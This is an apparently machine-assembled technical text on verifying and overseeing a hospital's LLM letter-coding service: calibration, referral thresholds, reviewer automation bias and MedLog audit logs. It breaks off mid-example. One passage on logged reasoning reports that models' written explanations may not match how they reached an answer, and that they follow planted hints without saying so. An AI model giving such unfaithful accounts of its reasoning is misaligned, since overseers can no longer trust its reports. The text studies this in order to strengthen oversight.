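When a check fails, the simplest repair is to let the model try again. Abdullah and colleagues tested this as a comparison method in their work on training safer models. Software checked a 7-billion-parameter model's answers for drug conflicts and dangerous effects on the body, and the model could rewrite a failed answer up to three times. Physicians still found physiologically impossible statements in about 9.8% of the answers. The result shows that an answer can pass the checks and still be wrong, although the scenarios were artificial and the model was small.

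Letting the model retry after a failed check can also let more errors through. Suppose the model misreads a letter on every attempt, and the check has a 90% chance of catching each wrong answer. With one attempt, a wrong answer gets through 10% of the time. With up to three retries, the chance rises to 34%, if the check's misses are independent. The hospital should therefore limit the number of retries.

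Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis*, propose a design called CLEAR-Med that allows only one. CLEAR-Med answers researchers' questions about a table of 532 newborns with brain injury from a lack of oxygen. One model turns the question into a database query, runs it and drafts an answer. Fixed rules then check, among other things, the arithmetic, the units and whether the query covers the right group of patients.

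If the draft passes, a second model from a different company receives the question, the query, the result and the draft. It must choose one of three responses:

- It can accept the draft, which the system then releases together with the query behind it.
- It can request a repair. It may describe the problem but can't supply a replacement number, so the first model has to run a new query and the new draft goes through every check again.
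- It can abstain, in which case the system gives no answer.

The system also abstains after a second failure, or if the second model's response is missing or malformed. Dehkalani and colleagues prove that every released answer satisfies all the properties the rules encode, provided the database works correctly and no rule passes an answer that violates its property. The proof doesn't cover clinical judgements that nobody has written as a rule.

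Dehkalani and colleagues have so far evaluated only the first model's drafts. On 25 questions, each asked five times, 66.4% of the drafts were correct, compared with 12.0% of answers from ChatGPT without access to the database. Before adopting the design, a hospital would mainly need to know how many of the incorrect drafts the second model would catch and how many correct ones it would reject.

The invented hospital could adapt it by giving the second model the letter, the proposed entry and the sentence the entry relies on. If the second model abstained, the case would go to a clinician. This second check adds at least one model call for every letter that passes the rules. The rules should still check numbers, because the language-model judges in Ghafouri's study had the most trouble with misreported clinical values.

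Repairs to generated text should also leave clinical decisions to clinicians. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* advises sending every alert to a clinician and never changing medications automatically. The hospital's software could correct "apixiban" to "apixaban" when the letter has the right spelling. If a repair would change the drug, dose or frequency, a clinician should see both versions.

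### Negation

If the model drops the "no" from "no evidence of atrial fibrillation", both texts still yield the same disease name and the comparison passes. To prevent this, the software has to mark each mention as affirmed or denied before comparing the texts. Abdullah and colleagues do something similar when they score answers, leaving out terms that the text negates.

Simple keyword filters have the opposite problem. *Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a wound-care assistant that assigns the highest risk level to text containing words such as "crepitus", a crackling under the skin that can indicate a dangerous infection. Matching the word alone would also raise the alarm for "no crepitus". Marking negation helps with both problems but is prone to error. In "no chest pain or breathlessness, atrial fibrillation persists", for example, the software must apply "no" to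 the first two findings but not the third.

The brother's diabetes needs another label, because the letter affirms the disease but attributes it to someone else.

### Timing

Suppose a cardiologist's letter says that a patient stopped warfarin, an older blood thinner, in March and is now starting apixaban. An output that lists both as current drugs would pass a check that every drug name appears in the letter, even though taking the two together can cause serious bleeding. An interaction database could catch this error, but it would miss the same error if the two drugs were compatible.

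Dates are difficult to check even in drug safety, where the order of events helps determine whether a drug caused a reaction. Of the translations that Hakim and colleagues studied, 23% had problems with the time between taking a drug and the start of the reaction. Comparing the dates in the original and the translation would catch a date that the model invented, but not two genuine dates that it had attached to the wrong events.

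### Omission

A two-way name check can detect a missing drug, but much of the important information in a letter can't be looked up by name. If the cardiologist asks the patient to pause apixaban for two days before an operation, an entry that omits this instruction still has the right drug, dose and frequency. In Hakim and colleagues' study, experts rated only 39% of the translations as fully complete.

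The hospital can lose less information about temporary changes by adding a field for them to the extraction form and flagging the field if it is empty when the letter contains words such as "pause" or "until". This works only for the kinds of information that the form's designers thought to include.

### A real drug for the wrong reason

The cardiologist may also prescribe bisoprolol to slow her patient's heart rate. If the model writes "bisoprolol for high blood pressure", the error passes every check, because the drug is in the letter, the dose is right and a knowledge graph would list high blood pressure as a condition bisoprolol treats. A year later, a doctor who sees normal blood pressure readings might stop the drug, and the patient's heart rate could rise again.

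Evidence from outside medicine suggests that models may choose a real but wrong option much more often than they invent one. *DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as assistants for factory maintenance. Each model received a troubleshooting flowchart and had to name the next step. When an operator reported something that the flowchart didn't cover, the models invented a step in 2.2% to 8.6% of cases and chose a real step that didn't apply in 15.7% to 67.4%. Gil de Avalle and colleagues warn that restricting a model to valid steps can hide its mistakes, because the wrong answer looks like part of the procedure.

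*Confident but unsupported*, which examines how models assess liver injury from drugs, points out that an answer can cite valid records and still overstate what they show. According to *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, clinical models often make unsafe recommendations that are hard to detect without systematic review.

To catch the bisoprolol error, the software has to check the drug and its reason together against the sentence in the letter that links them. Letters often omit the reason because it is obvious to another cardiologist, so the model has to infer it and the software has no sentence to check it against. In such cases, the hospital should leave the reason blank or have a clinician confirm it.

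## Using confidence scores to send cases to clinicians

An entry such as "bisoprolol for high blood pressure" can pass every fixed check and still be wrong. Clinicians don't have time to read every letter, so the invented hospital wants to give each entry a confidence score, a number meant to track the probability that the entry is correct. The hospital would release entries with high scores and send the rest to clinicians. This works only if wrong entries tend to score lower than right ones, and if clinicians notice the errors in the entries they receive. The evidence on both points is mixed.

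### How to compute a score

The cheapest score uses the token probabilities that the model computes anyway. For an answer whose n tokens have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the software averages the logarithms and converts the result back:

c = exp( [ log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ ] / n )

Averaging the token probabilities prevents long answers from scoring low merely because they have more tokens. A code written in three tokens with probabilities 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70 scores 0.87, their geometric mean. The software should use the probabilities from before any masking, because masking can inflate them. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) computes confidence similarly, as the highest probability among a fixed set of possible answers.

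Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the tokens v that could come next:

H = − Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "5 mg", 0.08 to "2.5 mg" and 0.02 to one other continuation, the entropy is 0.38, using natural logarithms. If two doses each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if the two equally likely continuations are "twice a day" and "every 12 hours", although the choice between them hardly matters to the patient.

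The hospital can also prompt the model to state its confidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for the three best guesses and the probability that each is correct. This method can be used even with rented models that don't return token probabilities. But the model generates these probabilities as text, so they need not reflect its real error rate.

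Another approach is to run the same prompt several times with random sampling and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten runs produce I48.9, the score is 0.7. For free text, semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, usually by having a model judge whether two answers imply each other, and then computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose five of ten answers are "twice a day", four are "every 12 hours" and one is "once a day". Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives 0.33, which better reflects the clinical doubt. Codes don't need this grouping, because identical codes already have the same meaning.

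Ten answers per letter would mean 20,000 model calls a day. The answers will also agree perfectly if the model misreads the letter the same way every time. The Finnish study used a somewhat harder test, which compared the model's answers to two wordings of each question.

Finally, a separate grader can score the proposed entry against the letter. The grader can be a different model or another call to the same model, though the same model may repeat its original mistake. A hospital that runs its own model can instead train a small classifier on the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally at the last token. The classifier learns from answers that someone has already marked right or wrong, then predicts whether a new answer is correct.

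### Discrimination and calibration

A score discriminates well if right answers usually score higher than wrong ones, which AUROC measures. It is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The software sorts N answers into M bins by score and averages the gaps between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its number of answers nₘ:

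ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

Suppose 800 of 1,000 entries have a mean confidence of 0.95 and 88% are correct, while the other 200 have a mean of 0.65 and 60% are correct. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.066.

A low ECE can be misleading. If 81% of a model's answers are correct, a program that assigns every answer a confidence score of 0.81 has an ECE of zero, but it cannot identify which answers need review.

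In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) found something close to this in practice. They work for Egen AI, a company, and tested a small, 2-billion-parameter model on general questions. The table also shows resolution, which measures how much accuracy varies between answers with different scores (higher is better).

| Score | Calibration error | Resolution |
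|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the hidden state | 0.22 | 0.064 |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.051 |
| Separate grading call to the same model | 0.07 | 0.029 |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.012 |
| Same score for every answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained classifier had the worst calibration but was the best at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of about 0.88. Token probability reached 0.80. The model's stated confidence was close to chance and took only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers. Releasing only the answers with a stated confidence above 0.5 gave an accuracy of 82%, compared with 80% for all answers. With the same cut-off applied to the classifier's score, 95% of the released answers were correct, and they included 76% of all correct answers.

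Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. The hospital can check the scores against a set of entries that its own coders have marked. If, for example, only 88% of the entries with a raw score near 0.95 are correct, the software can report 0.88 for them instead. This correction keeps the entries in the same order, so it can't fix a score that ranks them badly.

These results come from one small model, and over 98% of the questions were reading comprehension with the answer in a given passage, which is at least similar to extracting a dose from a letter. On the 164 questions without a passage, the trained classifier had an AUROC of only 0.62. Alves and Vermeersch also describe its performance on unfamiliar datasets as modest, so a hospital would need to test such a classifier again whenever a new clinic joined.

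Clinical tests also show that a score can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about medical images. A score based on the probability of the chosen answer was among the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones for 11 of the models, but among the worst calibrated for several. The paper recommends setting referral thresholds with a score that ranks well and showing clinicians one that is well calibrated. A hospital with enough marked entries may not need two scores, since it can recalibrate the one that ranks best.

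Averages also hide differences between groups of patients. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often had better accuracy and calibration, but that the advantage varied significantly by medical specialty and type of question. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis*, studied notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi and reported that general models not trained for the task had unstable calibration, particularly in the languages with less training data. A score of 0.95 may therefore correspond to a different accuracy for an English cardiology letter than for a Punjabi orthopaedic one, so the hospital should check calibration separately for each large group.

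### When the more certain translations were worse

All these methods assume that a model is more often wrong when it is uncertain. Hakim and colleagues found the opposite in their translations of Japanese side-effect reports. They averaged the token entropy over each translation and compared the averages with ratings by drug-safety experts. Translations rated clinically accurate had higher entropy than those rated inaccurate (p = 0.0031 after correction for nine comparisons), as did those with a mixed accuracy rating (p = 0.043). Similarly, translations without wrong drug information had higher entropy than those with a mixed rating for this error (p = 0.028).

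Experts judged only 35% of the translations accurate, so reviewing 20 out of 100 at random would find about 13 inaccurate ones. Reviewing the 20 most uncertain translations, those with the highest entropy, would probably find fewer. Reviewers would spend much of their time on accurate translations while the service released inaccurate ones as reliable.

Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been inappropriately confident about the cases it was likely to get wrong, and say the pattern needs further investigation. Repetition and omission are two other plausible explanations, though the study tested neither. The study's experts noted repeated information among the errors, and repeated text is easy to predict, so it lowers the average entropy. Omissions could have a similar effect, because a translation that leaves out a difficult passage has no uncertain tokens from that passage.

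Averaging over a whole document may be part of the problem. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, token probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when they averaged it over the answer alone, but only 0.64 when they included the formatting and a longer explanation. The hospital should therefore compute a separate score for each code, drug and dose.

The model that Hakim and colleagues used is old and small, and the result may not apply to a current model writing short codes. Reversing the rule and referring the most certain cases would also be a mistake, because a different model could show the usual pattern. The safest response is to test whether wrong entries score lower on a set of marked letters, both before using any score and after every change of model. If they don't, the hospital has no basis for using that score to choose which cases to refer.

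Hakim and colleagues also used entropy to highlight doubtful words in a translation, with the strongest colour for the most uncertain 1% of tokens. Highlighting could help a reviewer even if the average entropy for the whole document is useless. But they showed only one case, which is too little evidence to tell whether reviewers would catch more errors with highlighting.

### Confident answers without evidence

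A model's stated confidence can remain high even when it has been given no evidence for its answer. *Confident but unsupported*, the 2026 study of liver injury from drugs, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other models on 47 drugs. The models first rated each drug's risk from memory, then rated it again using only a packet of abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical literature. For the second rating, they were told to abstain if the packet contained no direct evidence.

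The packet had none for 38 of the drugs. When the models answered from memory, they abstained on 5.3% to 33.3% of these drugs, depending on the model. When they had the packet and the instruction, they abstained on all 38.

The researchers also looked for cases where a model rated a drug low-risk with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100, although reference databases link the drug to liver injury. All five models gave such answers from memory. With the packet, only one model did, and only once. A rule that referred only answers with a stated confidence below 70 to clinicians would have released all of these answers.

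Expert review makes the result less alarming. The drugs included cetirizine, a common allergy medicine, and metformin, and a low-risk rating may be reasonable for such drugs. Two experts read 24 of the low-risk answers. One considered every rating reasonable, and the other accepted 22 but flagged three answers as too reassuring. One of those three gave a risk score of zero with high confidence, which the expert considered excessive even though a low-risk rating was defensible.

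The perfect abstention rate also doesn't show that the models recognised gaps in their knowledge. Separate software had searched the literature and classified the evidence, and the prompt specified when to abstain. The software missed relevant abstracts for 5 of the 14 drugs that had them. The extra caution was a drawback for one model, Qwen3.6-35B, which gave a definite risk level in only 25.9% of its answers even when direct evidence was available. The other four did so in at least 88.9%.

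The invented hospital can apply the same idea to letters. If the software can't find a sentence in the letter that supports an entry, the entry goes to a reviewer, whatever its confidence score. The hospital should also test how the score changes when information is missing. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) provides a suitable design for this test. It compares models' confidence with their accuracy on clinical questions where the information is uncertain or the correct answer is not among the options.

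### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a score into a set of possible answers with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right one. To have the right code in the set at least 95% of the time, the hospital would do the following:

1. Coders mark the right code for 499 letters that the model has not trained on.
2. For each letter, the software computes 1 minus the model's probability for the right code. A large value means that the model considered the right code unlikely.
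3. It sorts the 499 values and takes the 475th smallest, because (499 + 1) × 0.95 = 475. Suppose this value is 0.85.
4. For a new letter, it keeps every code whose value is at most 0.85, which means every code with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives I48.9 a probability of 0.80 and R00.2 a probability of 0.12, the set contains only I48.9 and the hospital can release it. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, the set contains both codes and a reviewer chooses. An empty set should also go to a reviewer.

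The guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets and more referrals. It depends on exchangeability, which means that the new letter and the 499 marked ones must be equally likely to have arrived in any order. A new template, a new clinic, a disease outbreak or an attacker who designs a letter to fool the model can break this assumption.

The 95% is also an average over all letters. Suppose the set omits the right code for 3% of the day's 1,900 general letters and 43% of its 100 neurology letters. That is 57 + 43 = 100 misses out of 2,000, or 5%, so the guarantee holds even though the system works very poorly for neurology patients. Marking a separate sample of letters for each clinic solves this, but only for clinics with enough letters.

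The guarantee doesn't apply directly to the released letters either. If only 1,000 of the 2,000 letters have a single code in their set, all 100 misses could be among them, in which case 10% of the released codes would be wrong. A related group of methods, known as risk control, addresses this more directly. Alves and Vermeersch explain that these methods choose the threshold to keep the error rate below a set limit, and that their guarantee holds for samples of limited size.

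Without such a method, the hospital can choose a threshold and then have coders check a fresh random sample of entries above it. If they find no errors among about 600 entries, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%. This too applies only while new letters remain similar to those sampled.

### Deriving the referral threshold

Raising the threshold reduces coverage, the share of letters that the service releases without referral. It should also reduce the error rate, the share of releases that are wrong. The hospital has to report both, because a service that refers almost everything can easily have a low error rate.

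The best threshold depends on costs. Let p be the calibrated probability that an entry is correct, E the cost of an error that reaches the record, R the cost of a review and d the chance that the reviewer catches an error. If the hospital releases the entry, the expected cost is

(1 − p) · E

If it refers the entry, it pays for the review and for any error the reviewer misses:

R + (1 − p) · (1 − d) · E

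Referral is cheaper when the second amount is smaller than the first. Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − d)E from both leaves R < (1 − p) · d · E, which gives the rule:

refer if p < 1 − R / (d · E)

Suppose a review costs 4, an error costs 200 and reviewers catch 80% of errors. The confidence threshold for release is then 1 − 4/(0.8 × 200) = 0.975. An entry with a confidence of 0.95 has an expected cost of 10 if released and 6 if referred, so a reviewer should see it. For an entry at 0.99, the expected costs are 2 if released and 4.4 if referred, so the hospital should release it.

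| Cost of an error | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch one third |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.975 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.9975 | 0.994 |

When reviewers miss more errors, each review achieves less, so the threshold falls and the hospital refers fewer cases. The total cost still rises. A hospital with a poor catch rate should therefore try to improve its reviews before it uses the formula to justify fewer of them.

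The rule assumes that reviewers never change a correct entry to an incorrect one. If they do this to 0.5% of correct entries, the threshold in the main example falls from 0.975 to about 0.969. The rule also requires accurate confidence scores near the top of the scale, where evidence is limited. If coders check 400 entries with scores near 0.975 and find 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 96% to 99%. A score with only a few distinct values, such as the stated confidence in Alves and Vermeersch's test, can't distinguish 0.97 from 0.98.

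### How much time reviewers need

Suppose the 0.975 threshold sends 15% of the 2,000 letters for review. At two minutes each, the 300 reviews take ten hours a day, or five hours for each of two reviewers. If a new letter template raises the rate to 25%, the reviews take almost 17 hours. Without more reviewer time, the backlog would grow by 200 letters a day.

Suppose the model makes an error in 100 of the 2,000 letters, and the threshold refers 83 of these to reviewers. The service then releases 17 wrong entries among 1,700, an error rate of 1% at a coverage of 85%. Reviewers catch 80% of the 83 errors and miss 17, so 34 wrong entries reach the record after ten hours of review. Reviewing every letter at the same catch rate would leave 20 wrong entries but take 67 hours.

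Reviewers may need more than two minutes per referral. Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* describes a test in which two AI scribes took notes on 11 scripted consultations, each performed by two teams. Physicians needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each of the 44 notes, which had an average of 2.88 errors. At that speed, 300 referrals would take more than 22 hours. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing an AI-drafted message than writing one themselves. Checking a code is a smaller job than editing a page, but the hospital should time its own reviewers before deciding how many it needs.

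When there are more referrals than reviewers can handle, the hospital should hold the affected letters and review the most urgent first, unless it can add staff. Managers should not lower the threshold to clear the queue, because this releases entries that a person should read, according to the calculation used to set the threshold.

### Whether reviewers notice errors

The assumed catch rate of 80% looks high compared with the results of the best-known simulation of this kind of work, the 2025 study that Biro and Ratwani also describe. In that study, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained errors. One had a typing mistake, one gave outdated vaccination advice, one misstated the urgency of a possible blood clot, and one failed to address possible diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The physicians missed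 about two-thirds of the errors, and only one caught all four.

With a catch rate of one third, the hospital's reviewers would miss 55 of the 83 referred errors, and 72 wrong entries would reach the record instead of 34. The exact rate is uncertain because the simulation used only four errors. A missed typing mistake also matters far less than a missed emergency. But the rarity of errors alone doesn't explain the physicians' poor performance, since 22% of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, compared with 28% of the referred letters in the invented hospital.

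People also make worse judgements when a system suggests a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

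Training doesn't seem to prevent incorrect AI suggestions from misleading physicians. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI were given six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones, even though only about 70% of the participants consulted the model.

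Other clinicians rely too little on the AI. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that dermatologists usually kept their first opinion. They switched in only 10% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their opinion in 86% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

The difference may partly depend on whether clinicians form a view before seeing the suggestion. The dermatologists did, but a reviewer who opens a finished draft has no earlier opinion to defend. For important fields, the hospital could have reviewers enter the drug and dose from the letter before the software shows the model's version. This takes longer and would probably lead them to reject some correct entries, so it suits a few high-risk drugs better than all 300 referrals.

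The hospital can measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch by adding known errors to the review queue, with software that stops them from reaching the record. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100, the true rate is probably between about 72% and 88%. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, including omissions, which Biro and Ratwani found to be the most common error in the scribes' notes.

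### What to show the reviewer

A confidence score can help reviewers focus on doubtful entries, but a high score may also persuade them to accept an error. The best evidence of a benefit comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three other language models of different families.

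Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, so the true effect could be very small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The ratings came from other models, so the trial doesn't support displaying the first model's own stated confidence.

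*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a scoping review, found only two studies on displaying an AI system's certainty. In one, the display improved diagnostic performance overall, but clinicians did worse when the system showed high certainty. In the other, explanations given with low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts.

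Supporting evidence can also make physicians more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. When the model's advice had a supporting citation, physicians adopted correct advice more often (77%, compared with 34% without one) but resisted wrong advice less often (35%, compared with 92%).

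Showing reviewers the sentence behind each entry saves time and can expose an error, such as a diagnosis that belongs to the patient's brother. But a reviewer may read only that sentence and miss a correction on the next page. The hospital should show the sentence within the full letter and mark the specific field in doubt. It could leave out numerical scores for referred entries, because "94%" looks reassuring even when it is below the threshold. Biro and Ratwani suggest highlighting critical content such as medication names, which doesn't require a confidence score.

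### When to refer a case whatever its score

Some entries should always go to a clinician because the cost formula sets a threshold too high to verify in practice. If an error with a blood thinner costs 20,000 instead of 200, the threshold rises to 0.99975. To be 95% confident that entries above the threshold are that accurate, coders would have to check about 12,000 of them without finding an error. For a drug that appears in five letters a day, collecting that many would take more than six years.

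The hospital should therefore send a clinician the drug entry from every letter that starts, stops or changes a drug with a high risk of serious harm, such as a blood thinner, insulin or methotrexate. A clinician would review the cardiologist's apixaban entry even if it scored 0.999, while the service could release the diagnosis code from the same letter automatically. Reviewing 60 such letters a day would take two hours at two minutes each, though these entries need more time than that.

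A high score is irrelevant when a hard check has found a never event, such as a drug in the output that doesn't appear in the letter. It is also irrelevant when the letter is in a language the hospital hasn't tested, because the hospital has no evidence of what the score means in that language.

Confidence scores also can't detect false statements in a letter. The model could be 99% sure that it had correctly read the urgent care clinic's "No known drug allergies", and it would have read it correctly even though the statement is false. The system can send this case to a clinician only because the letter conflicts with the patient's record.

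## What a decision log records and how it is protected

Some wrong entries will reach the record despite these checks and reviews. When somebody finds one, the hospital has to work out whether the fault began with the letter, the model, a check or the reviewer. A decision log can show this, but it also puts a lot of patient data in one place, and an insider with something to hide has a reason to alter it.

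### What an ordinary audit log leaves out

Patient record systems already keep an audit log. HHS's *January 2017 cyber newsletter* (2017), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, gives the main purpose of such a trail as keeping a record of what programs and users do in a system. For the cardiologist's patient, the log might contain this line:

5 October 2026, 09:33:16, reviewer 18, patient 3307, medication entry saved

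This is enough to catch an employee who looks up a neighbour's record. But it doesn't include the text the model received, the model's version, its original proposal or the results of the checks. The line would be the same whether the reviewer had corrected a dangerous dose or approved a correct one without reading it.

The service has to record the decision when it happens, because running the letter through again later may not reproduce it. By then the hospital may have changed its prompt or code list, the provider may have retired the model, and staff may have updated the allergy records used in the checks. Even an unchanged model can answer differently, as Omar and colleagues found when they repeated identical prompts.

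### The nine fields of MedLog

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a protocol that creates one record each time a person or program calls an AI model. This includes calls whose output goes to another program, according to the *MedLog API Specification (0.0.1)* from Zitnik Lab, a Harvard group behind the protocol. Each record has nine fields, which arrive in five kinds of message.

| Field | What it records | Message |
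|---|---|---|
| Header | Identifiers, time and protocol version | All five |
| Model | The model and its version | Start |
| User | The person or program that called the model | Start |
| Target | The patient or other subject | Start |
| Inputs | What the model received | Start |
| Artifacts | Intermediate results, such as retrieved text | Artifact |
| Outputs | What the model produced for its users | Output |
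| Outcomes | What happened afterwards | Outcome |
| Feedback | Users' responses to the output | Feedback |

The specification is an early version, in which the header is labelled "metadata". MedLog's designers have since tried the protocol at four sites, where the records revealed problems such as risk scores that fell because laboratory results were out of date.

A log with one record per call grows quickly. The invented hospital calls a model at least twice for each letter, so it creates at least 4,000 records a day. In a MedLog pilot in San Diego, a system that answers questions for a report on sepsis care produced a median of 63 records per patient.

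MedLog allows a clinic with few resources to begin by recording only the header, model and outputs. That would be a weak start for the letter service, because an investigator couldn't tell a false letter from a misread one without the input.

The MedLog protocol creates a record only when a model is called, so there is no record of a letter that the identity check stops before any model runs. The hospital should write its own entry for each blocked letter, or it will be unable to count the false alarms of its intake checks.

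### How the messages build a record

The service builds the record as events happen:

1. Just before the model runs, the service sends a start message with the model, user, target and inputs.
2. It sends an artifact message for each intermediate result.
3. When a reviewer opens the proposal, it sends an output message with what the reviewer saw.
4. It sends a feedback message if the reviewer accepts, changes or rejects the proposal.
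5. It sends an outcome message when something follows from the output, which may be seconds or months later.

Zitnik Lab describes the log's endpoints, the addresses where software sends log messages, as write-once. The service can add a message but can't edit an earlier one, so a correction leaves the original in place.

Sending the start message first creates a record even if the model crashes or the provider never replies. The hospital can search each night for start messages with no output. If the service wrote the whole record at the end, failed calls would go unrecorded and the service would look more reliable than it is.

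Three identifiers link the messages. Each message has a unique event ID, all messages in one run share a run ID, and a parent event ID identifies the earlier message that the new one expands on. The specification requires only the event ID. The hospital should require all three, except that the first message in a run has no parent, because an outcome that arrives months later can be used only if someone can connect it to a call.

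The specification's output message is for content that a person sees. The service releases some entries automatically, without first showing them to a person, so the hospital needs a rule for logging them. For example, it could store the released text as an artifact and log its arrival in the patient record as an outcome.

The log can also fail. MedLog recommends that writing a record should never delay a model's output or an alert, which is right for an alarm in intensive care. A letter can wait a few minutes, so the letter service can fail closed, running the model only after the log has confirmed the start message.

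### One complete record

Suppose the first model call reads the cardiologist's letter correctly and puts "apixaban, 5 mg, twice a day" on the form. The second call then proposes "once a day". The table shows the second call's record, with invented values and shortened identifiers.

| Message and time | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Start, 09:14:07 | Header | Event E3, run 81, parent E2 (the completed form), 5 October 2026 |
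| | Model | Letter coder 3.2, prompt template 14, sampling settings |
| | User | Letter service |
| | Target | Patient 3307, letter 0922 |
| | Inputs | References to the form and prompt, with a hash of each; ICD-10 2019 edition; RxNorm September 2026 release |
| Artifact, 09:14:09 | Artifacts | Proposal: I48.9; apixaban 5 mg once a day |
| Artifact, 09:14:10 | Artifacts | Code in ICD-10: pass. Every drug in letter: pass. No allergy conflict: pass. Frequency matches form: **fail** |
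| | Artifacts | Confidence: I48.9, 0.991; apixaban entry, 0.940. Release threshold: 0.975 |
| | Artifacts | Diagnosis released. Drug entry referred because it is a blood thinner, failed a check and scored below the threshold |
| Outcome, 09:14:11 | Outcomes | Diagnosis I48.9 saved |
| Output, 09:31:50 | Outputs | Reviewer 18 opens the drug entry, with the full letter and a warning about the frequency |
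| Feedback, 09:33:15 | Feedback | Reviewer 18 changes "once a day" to "twice a day" |
| Outcome, 09:33:16 | Outcomes | Apixaban 5 mg twice a day saved |

An investigator can follow the parent ID back to the form, which has the right frequency, so the error began in the second call. The first call's record contains the anomaly score and the other intake results.

The log should record the threshold beside the score because the hospital may change the threshold. A score of 0.940 that leads to a referral in October might not lead to one in December. The log includes the terminology versions for the same reason.

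MedLog has no field specifically for checks, so the hospital has to store them as artifacts and agree on a fixed format. If one team writes "fail" and another writes "frequency looks wrong", software can't count the failures reliably.

In the London case, the reviewer reportedly saved the wrong version of the message. If the log had recorded the reviewer's correction separately from the saved text, software could have compared the two and found the difference immediately.

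*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough when people and AI share the work. It traces many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight, which a log of system events doesn't show. In the invented record, the reviewer corrected the entry 85 seconds after opening it. That doesn't prove the reviewer read the letter, but hundreds of approvals after two seconds each would be good evidence that nobody was reading.

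### The model's written reasoning

If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a record can store this text as an artifact. MedLog's designers suggest that clinicians could review the rationales behind outputs to guide care, but this trusts the text more than is justified.

The model's explanation may not match the computation that led to its answer. The model might propose "once a day" because that phrase follows many drug names in its training data, then write that the letter specifies a daily dose. Researchers who tested such explanations by planting hints in prompts found that models often follow a hint without mentioning it.

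The model's written reasoning can still be a useful clue. If it mentions "the patient's diabetes", the investigator has a reason to look for the sentence about her brother. A better test is for the hospital to run the logged prompt ten times unchanged and ten times without that sentence. If the diabetes code appears in nine of the first ten runs and none of the second ten, the sentence very probably caused it, regardless of the written reasoning. This test requires the exact prompt and the same model version, which the provider may have retired.

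### Making changes visible

A write-once endpoint stops the letter service from editing the log, but a database administrator may be able to change the stored records directly. Chained hashes make such changes detectable. They are the same kind of fingerprint that finds duplicate files, but each one covers both the new message and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

mᵢ is message number i, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

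In a toy version of the chain, each message is a three-digit number, the starting hash h₀ is 0, and each new hash is the last three digits of 7 × (previous hash) + message. Suppose an insider changes the second message to hide that the model was wrong.

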